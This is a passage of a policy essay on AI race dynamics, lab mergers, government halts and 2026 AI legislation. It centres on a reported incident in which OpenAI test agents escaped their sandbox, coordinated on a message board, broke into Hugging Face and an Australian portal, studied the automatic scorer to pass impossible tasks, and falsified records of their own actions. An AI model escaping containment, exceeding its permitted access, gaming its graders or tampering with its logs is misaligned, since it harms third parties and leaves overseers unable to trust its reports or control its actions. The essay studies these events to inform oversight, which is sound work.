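*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, makes the main theoretical case for having fewer competitors. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability *c* between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster worth 0 to everyone. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

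Suppose the teams know one another's abilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s* and the second team lets it win, the second team's expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). If the second team instead cuts its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, it wins, and its expected payoff is about *s* − Δ. It will therefore hold back only if *s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader can set its safety as high as Δ/*e* before its rival does better by overtaking.

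The running example fits this formula if full safety costs 10 months, so that a 4-month lead is 0.4.

| Situation | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 4-month lead, enmity 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Merger with the second team, next rival 7 months behind, enmity 1 | 0.7 | 30% |
| 4-month lead, enmity 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 4-month lead, enmity 0.4 or less | 1 | 0% |

The merger halves the danger by removing the closest competitor. Halving the enmity reduces the danger even more, without a merger, because a rival that would be fairly content to see a careful leader win has less reason to take risks. With its clause, OpenAI is in effect declaring low enmity towards careful projects. The promise could make the race safer long before OpenAI had to step aside, if a rival believed it.

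The average gap between the best two teams also shrinks as more teams compete. If *μ* is 2, enmity is 1 and everyone knows everyone's ability, the average chance of disaster is about 42% with two teams and 67% with five. If no team knows even its own ability, the chance is 0% with two teams and 60% with five. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found it surprising that more information raises the risk. A leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay ahead, while teams that don't know anyone's ability have less reason to.

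This is a problem for Altman and Brockman's plan to publish OpenAI's progress on perplexity, because those figures show companies how close the race is. But the teams in the model can't make agreements, and companies that want to pause together need the same information to check that the others have stopped. Publishing it could therefore be harmful unless companies have agreed to pause.

The model also assumes that the first powerful AI settles the race, that safety only slows a team down, and that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. Pachocki's observation that alignment has advanced along with general AI progress counts against the second assumption. If the first powerful system didn't settle the race, a merged leader would still face a careless company later. The model also values the winner's prize the same however much power it brings, so it leaves out the most serious objection to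 merging, the concentration of power.

### Concentrated power and shared mistakes

A company that no competitor can match could use its systems to gain political as well as commercial power. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, weighed this risk against the benefits of less racing. Merging the Western projects would end the race among them, but Hadshar and Davidson found the effect on the race with China unclear. A single project could pool computing power and pull further ahead, but its creation could also alarm China into speeding up. They found the effect on security unclear too, because a single project might get better government protection but also attract larger attacks.

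They were more confident that centralising would concentrate power, because a single project would have no Western competitor to keep it in check and everyone else would probably have less access to advanced AI. Their best guess was that centralising would do more harm than good, though they were very uncertain. They thought it more useful to improve whichever arrangement came about than to push for one project.

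A merger between two of several companies is a much smaller step than the single project that Hadshar and Davidson feared, but in the example it leaves the leader 3 months short. To remove the shortfall without faster checking, mergers would have to include every company less than 10 months behind, which by the public estimates means most of the serious competitors in the world. Mergers that remove more of the shortfall would also bring the industry closer to that single project.

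Merged companies may also share mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two safety teams each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw and that their errors are independent. If both teams check the same system, the chance that both miss the flaw is 4%. If a merger replaces them with one team using one method, the chance is 20%. If the companies instead stay separate and each releases its own system with a similar flaw, checked only by its own team, the chance that at least one flaw gets through is 36%. The best arrangement in this example is one system checked by two independent teams, which companies could approach by exchanging testers without merging.

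### Merger review

A merger would also have to clear antitrust review. In the United States, section 7 of the Clayton Act bans mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Companies planning a large merger have to notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days at first. If the agencies ask for more evidence, the full investigation often takes about a year. The companies must operate separately until it ends, so a leader that announced a merger on the day it began its checks might still be waiting for approval in month 10.

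Regulators probably wouldn't approve a merger anyway, because they look hardest at mergers between leading competitors. In a 1963 case about two Philadelphia banks, the Supreme Court held that a merger that substantially lessens competition isn't lawful just because it has other social benefits. Companies would therefore struggle to win by arguing that a merger makes AI safer. Looser arrangements also carry legal risks. For example, AI subscribers have sued AI companies over their alleged slowdown agreement (Finance.ua's *Користувачі ChatGPT, Claude, Grok та Gemini подали позов проти розробників ШІ*).

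OpenAI's nonprofit must also approve any sale of the company's material assets, and must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. Most of these obstacles would shrink if the government wanted the merger, but the government would then become a partner, which Hadshar and Davidson counted among the ways that power could concentrate.

### Choosing whom to help

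The Charter limits help to a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project, so OpenAI would have to judge whether a competitor qualifies without seeing its internal work. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposed shared standards in November so that cautious companies don't fall behind. But a company needs to know much more about a rival to step aside for it than to follow the same rules, because stepping aside means giving up its own chance to do better.

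Embedded evaluators could supply some of this knowledge, but they would be judging how the rival behaves under competitive pressure. Once its nearest competitor had stopped, the rival might become more careful, or less careful because it had no close competitor left to fear. A company that had already moved its staff and computers to the rival would find it hard to take them back.

The leader could protect itself by lending computing power month by month, on condition that the rival follows an agreed programme of checks and allows outside inspections. Those terms would take time to negotiate, and the leader in the example has 4 months. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that it would work out the specifics case by case, and it doesn't appear to have published any since.

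## Evidence of danger before governments: the Hugging Face break-in

A leading developer that can't stop alone, and has no rival it trusts enough to help, can take its case to a government. A government can order every developer on its territory to stop, including those that would never sign an agreement, and can keep punishing any that cheat. The government needs a reason to act, and the leader may be the first to have one, because the most capable system is likely to be the first to do something alarming and its developer sees the logs before anyone else.

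In the running example, the leader stops building and begins 10 months of checks with a rival 4 months behind. If the leader takes its evidence to a government that halts everyone in month 3, the rival is still a month short of the leader's system and stays there while the leader finishes. If the halt comes in month 5, the rival already has a system as capable as the leader's, and the government has two unverified systems to restrict. A slow government response may therefore help little more than no response at all.

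### Doubts about the idea

People had doubts about this option before the break-in, partly because the evidence may be ambiguous. Models often misbehave in tests, and a developer can usually point to something odd about the test. The leader's case is weaker still if nothing has gone wrong, because officials then have no event to react to, only an unfinished set of checks that can't yet show the model is safe.

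Officials may also suspect the company's motives, because a leader that asks a government to halt everyone is asking it to stop competitors while the leader is ahead. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has already expressed a similar suspicion in the antitrust debate. A warning is easier to believe if the company loses something by giving it.

Evidence that a system is dangerous is usually also evidence that it is powerful, so disclosing it gives competitors and foreign governments a reason to hurry. If the leader keeps the details confidential, outsiders can't check them and will be more suspicious of its motives.

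### Who knew what, and when

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for download. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of their usual safeguards off to measure their full ability. It had meant each agent to work alone in an isolated environment, but some got out through an internal software service, reached the internet, and used exposed login credentials to get into Hugging Face's systems. Most of these agents were running on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

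OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that gives dates for what its own staff noticed.

| Date | Inside OpenAI | Outside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training get onto the internet without permission, and around this time an internal team notices | Nobody knows |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm. On-call staff trace it to a test and advise that the test need not stop | Nobody knows |
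| 5–7 July | After an outage, staff find that agents had taken over an internal service. They shut it down, add restrictions and resume cyber tests | The maker of the service learns of the flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, and OpenAI doesn't notice | Hugging Face comes under attack |
| 16–17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | Hugging Face announces the attack |
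| 19–20 July | A new alarm leads staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI starts a wider shutdown of the models involved | OpenAI tells the public |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), identifies when OpenAI realized that it had caused the attack. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them.

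So OpenAI, the company best placed to warn a government, didn't know for 55 days that it had anything to warn about. Different staff had seen parts of the problem, but the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped that the agents were communicating. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. Because of Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI never had to decide whether to reveal an attack that nobody else knew about, as a leading developer with private evidence would.

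### What METR's investigation added

OpenAI invited two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August, spoke to nine researchers and obtained about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning notes. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on the same day as OpenAI's report.

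The investigators found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents put their own tasks at risk to run experiments that would be useful to the others. Many wrote in their notes that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway. At least one described another agent's activity as malicious and refused to take part, according to an excerpt in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*.

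Both OpenAI and Hugging Face's investigators described agents looking for the answers to their test, but METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass tasks that were impossible to do properly. The agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some faked entries, all of them small trials. Studying the scorer and falsifying records is closer than stealing answers to what verified alignment has to rule out, because the developer relies on the scorer and the records to know what its system is doing.

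OpenAI called the episode an outlier that needed a rare combination of circumstances, including impossible tasks. But METR notes that the test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way, so at least that circumstance was common. OpenAI also found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the test when it ran them with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. This is more reassuring about ChatGPT than about models still inside the laboratory, where a leading developer keeps its most capable ones.

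METR disclosed several limits of its investigation. OpenAI set the questions and the dates, which excluded the signs in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, although METR says that, except where noted, nothing important to the conclusions was removed. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It also said it worried while drafting that a report could discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

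A LessWrong commenter blamed OpenAI for the terms and wanted it to allow the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. The commenter also wanted the law to require companies to accept such access after serious incidents. METR has since urged fuller investigations that trace misbehaviour back to the training that caused it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that these could take weeks or months, though a narrower initial investigation could establish basic facts sooner.

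In an essay for Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last one.

### The Senate, the FTC and California

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an inquiry into OpenAI on 10 September, according to Solender and Curi (2026), *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*. That was seven weeks after OpenAI's announcement but only 15 days after the two detailed reports. Hawley asked 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October, and complained that it was reckless to go on testing after staff had detected the behaviour, according to Stanciuc (2026), *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI's own dates support that complaint. He also gave recent warnings that AI could threaten human existence as a reason for the inquiry, according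 to Kapko (2026), *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) shows that Democrats were concerned too. Hawley's inquiry appears to have produced no public hearing or findings by early December.

The FTC's investigation is harder to attribute to the break-in. It became public on 30 September, but Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, dates its start to before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. If so, the disclosure can't have caused it. The incidents did shape what came next. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that in mid-October the agency sent both companies legal demands for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. By then, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed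 by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, Ferguson had suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone.

On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, on the day the company was pitching its shares to investors (Curi (2026), *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in, though its models had broken into three organisations. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case against either company by early December. It can sue over unfair or deceptive practices, but a win would bind only the companies it had sued.

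The FTC probe also covers METR (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). Whatever the agency wants from METR, other outside investigators may now think harder before agreeing to look into an incident.

California went furthest when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and the nonprofit foundation that controls it on 16 November, alleging that poor safeguards had made the break-in "entirely foreseeable" (Grande 2026, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*). According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times but made only 27 of those incidents public. The state further alleges that in the September case that preceded OpenAI's second pause, OpenAI's systems detected an escaped agent within minutes,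 but the training run continued for two more hours. No court has tested these claims, and a loss of control doesn't necessarily mean that an agent carried out a successful attack.

California is seeking penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe up to $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The state is also seeking an injunction, which could matter more because a court could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, but it would not restrict other developers.

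### The Security Council and the channel with China

On 23 September, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI, the Associated Press reported. Eleven days earlier, Amodei had cited the break-in as a reason to slow down. The briefing came from company heads and obliged no government to act, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a binding resolution. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi Jinping asked for safety coordination, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Council appears to have taken no binding step by early December.

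When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed on what the Chinese foreign ministry called a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that American officials had announced plans for such a line before the meeting. The break-in made the case for a channel easier to explain. The researcher Christopher LaRoche argued in November that if agents run by a company in one country got into sensitive infrastructure in the other, the first country's government would have no obvious way to show that it hadn't ordered an attack. Neither government appears to have given the break-in as its reason for agreeing.

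Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, and investors and analysts were asking what would count as an incident. The Shenzhen meeting produced an understanding that people must stay involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included it. Nobody appears to have announced that the channel is working. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

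A working channel could carry a warning to Beijing that a kind of system was dangerous, which might give China a reason to hold back its own developers. But the leader needs more than a warning, because a warning would not require China to act.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later. In the earlier case, it told Hugging Face on the same day it connected its agents to the attack, and told the public the next day.

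The delay doesn't prove that OpenAI was hiding anything. It may have needed time to establish what had happened, and in August it was already investigating a much larger incident. But Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on it before OpenAI understood its own part, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack secret. A government deciding whether to rely on companies for early warnings would learn more from the Australian case, in which the victim was itself a government and still had to wait. OpenAI's report came on the day Hawley's inquiry opened, but nothing public connects the two.

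### What moved officials, and how long it took

The evidence that most persuaded officials was damaging to the company that supplied it. Hawley built his complaint on what OpenAI's staff had known before the attack, and California built much of its case on the difference between what OpenAI told investigators and what it told the public. The evidence also included dates and an outside victim's own account, and independent researchers had read the raw transcripts. Much of the doubt about self-interest went away because few people would suspect OpenAI of inventing a story that made it look careless.

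It also focused officials' attention on OpenAI. They asked who was at fault, as people naturally do after an accident, and fault leads to penalties for one company. A leader that wants everyone to stop has to show that the danger is common to the field. METR's report hints at this by mentioning that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards.

A test by the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, came closer to providing that kind of evidence. Its staff covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and obtained material useful for planning attacks from all four within 12 hours, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the study, is planning hearings in the new Congress and wants legislation. The test produced evidence without a break-in and without letting companies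 choose what to reveal. But it covered misuse by people, and a comparable test of whether the four companies' most capable systems behave when unwatched would be much harder to build.

Public opinion was shifting at the same time. CBS News cites a poll in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* attributes the better prospects for safety legislation to Democratic gains in the midterm elections and to worries about security and jobs. The break-in probably added to those worries, but no one has measured by how much. The only halts to training were voluntary. There is no public evidence that disclosure spurred rivals to speed up, as some feared, but a developer that had sped up for that reason would be unlikely to say so.

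The pace of the response is a more serious problem for the leader. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI understood what its agents had done:

| Event | Days later |
|---|---|
| OpenAI tells the public | 1 |
| OpenAI and METR publish their reports | 37 |
| Hawley opens his inquiry | 52 |
| Trump and Xi agree to set up a channel | 67 |
| The FTC sends its demands for documents | about 86 |
| California sues | 119 |

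A four-month lead that started on 20 July would have run out on 20 November, four days after California sued, and no government had ordered anyone to stop by then. If the lead had started with the first signs on 26 May, it would have run out before the FTC sent its demands. This was a vivid incident with a named victim, so a leader whose only evidence is an unfinished set of checks would probably wait longer for a government to act.

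A leader could do much of that work beforehand. Someone needs the authority to connect separate alarms and stop a test. The on-call staff on 27 June either lacked that authority or didn't use it. The company should keep its records where its agents can't alter them. METR could not fully exclude tampering, because agents had gained administrator access to the system holding the message board the day before OpenAI copied it. The company also has to agree terms for outside investigators in advance, covering their access, their right to publish and a confidential version of their report for officials, with the details that would help rivals. METR planned two days but needed six because the first sets of data were too narrow.

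The leader should also arrange for the same tests to be run on its rivals' systems, perhaps by evaluators embedded at several companies. While it is still ahead, it could say publicly what result would make it ask for a halt and what it would give up itself, so that a later request looks less like a manoeuvre. None of the officials who acted in 2026 had the power to halt every developer, so the leader would also need to find someone who did and agree in advance on what evidence would justify using it.

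## The laboratories' requests for binding law

None of the officials who acted after the Hugging Face break-in could order every developer to stop, but a legislature could give someone that power. If a law holds every developer to the same standard, the leader loses much less by stopping. Developers don't have to trust their rivals' word, because inspectors can check compliance and courts can impose fines. Companies that obey a statute avoid most of the antitrust trouble that a negotiated pause would bring, because they haven't made a deal with one another. American courts also generally protect companies that lobby together for a law.

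Suppose a law forbids anyone to train a system more capable than the leader's until they have shown that their current system is safe. In the running example, the leader begins its 10 months of checks, and the rival matches its system in month 4 and has to stop too. If the rival's checks also take 10 months, the leader can move on in month 10 and the rival in month 14, so the leader keeps its 4-month lead. The third company, 7 months behind, also has to stop when it matches the leader's system. The rival would still have an unverified system from month 4, unless the law set a lower limit or restricted what the rival could do with that system.

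### What the companies asked for in 2026

Anthropic at first asked for transparency. In an essay of June 2026, Amodei listed the state laws it had supported in California, New York and Illinois, and wrote that it was time for "more serious and binding regulation of AI". He wanted regulation modelled on that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify an aircraft before airlines can fly it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* covers four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and the automation of AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that any model falling short of high safety standards should have its release "blocked or reversed". He also warned that legislation "moves very slowly".

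OpenAI had published its own framework eight days earlier. In July Sam Altman told reporters at the Capitol that he was open to mandatory testing before release, but that the "right version matters a lot", as quoted in thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. On 9 September the company called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Twelve days later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed a way to fit national and international standards together, with common measurements and incident-reporting rules, and argued that the United States should lead.

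The most specific request came on 30 November, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describe them in detail:

1. **Risk assessment requirements.** A company would have to assess the risks each time it started training a new frontier model or using one internally, as well as before releasing it. It would have to disclose serious incidents.
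2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. If a risk was unacceptable, officials could block release, internal use or training, following a defined procedure.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to do.
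4. **Speed limits on full recursive self-improvement.** After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next ones, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Officials could block the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. He would leave the thresholds to a qualified agency and doesn't suggest any values.

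The fifth principle is close to the law in the example above and would help the leader most. The waiting period would do less. *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* (Gupta) reports that Amodei compares it to a "control rod" in a reactor, because it would slow the loop in which AI builds better AI. With a 90-day wait, the leader couldn't use its new system to build a successor until month 3, and the rival, finishing in month 4, couldn't use its own until month 7. But the wait wouldn't make the rival finish any later, and both companies could go on building successors with their staff and older models. The wait would cover about 3 of the 10 months of checking unless the agency extended it, and Anthropic's own 14-day wait would cover far less.

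Several accounts of the essay mention the power to block a model, but officials need good evidence to use that power well. Zvi supports the first three principles but doubts that they are strong enough to constrain developers. He points out that companies already test their models and that a developer could probably game a risk report if it wanted to. Officials would also have to allow for models that recognise when they are being tested.

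### The state laws

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about serious incidents, normally within 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. The law doesn't allow the state to order a developer to delay a training run.

California's law penalises a large developer for breaking its own published plan, which could have made company promises more reliable. But the developer writes the plan and can revise it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. Anthropic wrote a separate document for the law, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as well. Zvi takes this as a sign that a company will, if necessary, make one submission for the law and another "for real". So California may be unable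 to enforce the limited promises in Appendix A.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. WXXI News reported that developers had to begin registering in November. Illinois passed SB 315 in early 2026, and Amodei groups it with the other two as transparency legislation. Illinois laws passed in the spring take effect the following 1 January unless they name another date.

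CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by a Washington research institute, found that states and countries still disagree about key definitions and about which developers to cover. This disagreement matters less for transparency rules than it would for a halt, because a company that operates everywhere can usually follow the strictest version. If only one state ordered a halt, a developer might train its model in another.

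### Two bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main requirements, which increase with the developer's size: descriptions of each model, risk management plans, independent audits and incident reports.

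The bill would also create an emergency shutdown power. An under secretary of commerce would enforce the law, and thezvi warned that if that official wasn't interested, nobody else could step in, because the bill as introduced would permanently displace state rules on the same subjects. His first impression, before reading the whole bill, was also that it doesn't require developers to reduce catastrophic risk below any particular level. A leading developer that hasn't finished its safety checks would have no emergency to show the under secretary, and if he is right, officials would have no required level of safety to hold its rival to.

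The reporting rules look stronger. *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a commentary on the bill, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require no harm. One is a developer losing control of a model. The commentary's author, who is not a lawyer, reads this as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, which the developer would have to report within 72 hours. On this reading, OpenAI would have owed a report on its agents' first escape by about the end of May, some seven weeks before it told the public anything. But its staff did not recognise the escape for what it was in May, so they would not have known to report it.

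On the same day, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers to keep the technical ability to restrict or shut down their systems, and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. Officials would have to match the order to the danger, and might start with reducing a system's computing power or disabling one capability, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Possible triggers include a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitors or pursuing a goal its developer never intended.

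Those triggers closely resemble an alignment failure, but the bill would miss many of the systems most likely to cause one. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that it covers only systems that cost more than $100 million to train, are offered to outsiders, and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face attack, which prompted the bill, began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released, so the bill probably wouldn't have covered it. The revenue requirement would also exclude a new model on the day of its release.

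The fine for defying an emergency order could be $20 million a day. A system earning $20 billion a year would bring in about $55 million a day, so its owner could pay the fine and keep running it. thezvi therefore thinks a court order or other government pressure would matter more than the fine.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

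Amodei welcomed the accord because it encouraged steps like those he had proposed. He also argued, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), that voluntary promises aren't enough because a single company that backs out can put the public at risk. A company's auditor or board committee might persuade it to delay a training run, but the other five would have no obligation to wait, and the leader would face the same problem as before.

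| Measure | Whom it binds | Could it delay a dangerous training run? | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | No | 1 January 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Probably not, as a transparency law | 1 January 2027 by the state's default rule |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No | 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers, with more duties for larger ones | Possibly, in an emergency | Not passed |
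| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies selling very large systems | No, since it covers systems already on sale | Not passed; rules due 90 days after enactment |
| White House accord | Six companies, by their own promise | Only if the company agrees | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| Amodei's five principles | Frontier companies | Yes | A proposal, with no bill yet |

These timetables are long compared with the lead of any one company. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the 18 months before it takes effect are more than four times as long as a four-month lead. A federal law could be quicker, but probably not quick enough for a leader that asks only when it needs one. Suppose a new Congress passes a bill in six months, which would be fast, and an agency then takes 90 days to write the rules. The law would take effect in month 9. The rival would have caught up five months earlier,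 and the leader would have one month of checking left.

Even so, a late law could stop both companies from moving on to a still more capable system. But to solve the leader's problem, a law must be in force before the lead begins to run out, with thresholds chosen and testers hired. Most of the companies' requests don't settle those details. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's June framework describes preemption of state law in far more detail than the thresholds, the measurements or the institutions for assessing models.

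### Trump, Bessent and the race with China

The administration's main objection is that slowing down would let China win. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, as quoted in Axios. "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters." Trump has made the same argument for lighter rules and has played down wider worries about AI. In mid-September he said the only guardrail needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", Axios reported. Later that month he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on the day he signed the accord he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

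Bessent's argument is strong against a pause long enough for China to overtake, but weaker against a delay shorter than the American lead. ChinaTalk put that lead at 6 to 7 months, so if every American company stopped and Chinese companies kept their usual pace, the leader in the example would be 3 or 4 months short of the 10 it needs. It would have enough time if ChinaTalk is right that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind without American work to copy. Nobody knows how quickly they would lose that help, since they could keep learning from models already on the market.

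Amodei proposes lengthening the American lead over China while slowing AI development at home. He wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off remote access to data centres and do more to stop Chinese companies from training on American models' output. The two parts depend on each other. Slowing down without export controls would use up the lead, and American companies might spend any time gained from the controls racing one another unless a domestic limit also applied.

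The administration is also less opposed to intervening than Trump's speeches suggest. In July the White House sent OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a draft framework for testing frontier models. It called the framework voluntary, but thezvi considered it mandatory in practice. thezvi also mentions that the government had used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 temporarily. Officials can therefore sometimes stop a company's product without a new law. But export controls don't specify in advance what companies must show to avoid a halt, so the leading developer can't plan around them.

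### Who would be shut out

Other critics think the companies want the rules for their own protection. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that Amodei's plan would let established companies write the rules and keep newcomers out, according to Freedom Bunker. He also objected that Amodei discussed aligning AI at length but said nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, notes that Anthropic had just gone public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion and argues that the proposed rules would rely on "a web of institutions" controlled by people close to the company.

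In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that asking for regulation had got Anthropic accused of regulatory capture, which is when an industry bends the rules meant for it to its own advantage. His main reply is that the law should apply only to frontier companies. A start-up with a small model would then have nothing to comply with. Le Pogam's worry is more realistic for a fast-growing company, which would face the full set of rules just as it became a serious competitor.

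The example at the start of this section shows why the suspicion is reasonable. The leader keeps its 4-month lead, which is valuable commercially as well as for safety, and a rival could fairly ask who set the limit just above the leader's current system. The charge of self-interest may therefore be true of a law that also makes everyone safer, and the answer to it depends on who chooses the thresholds and who pays the testers. Under Amodei's plan, an agency would choose the thresholds. But Anthropic pays Accenture, one of its evaluators, and arrangements like this make Hot Air's complaint persuasive to people who don't share its politics.

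Developers of open-weight models have a different problem, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The Kill Switch Act avoids this problem by covering only systems that a company hosts, but supporters of open models fear that a later government could extend it to them. They raised a similar objection to the FRONTIER Act because its regulator could move the thresholds. thezvi thinks these critics are asking for the impossible, since no law can let anyone publish any model and also prevent catastrophes. The treatment of open models matters to the leader because the best ones are only a few months behind. A law that exempted them would leave the leader with a rival that the law didn't bind.

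### Asking for laws and lobbying against them

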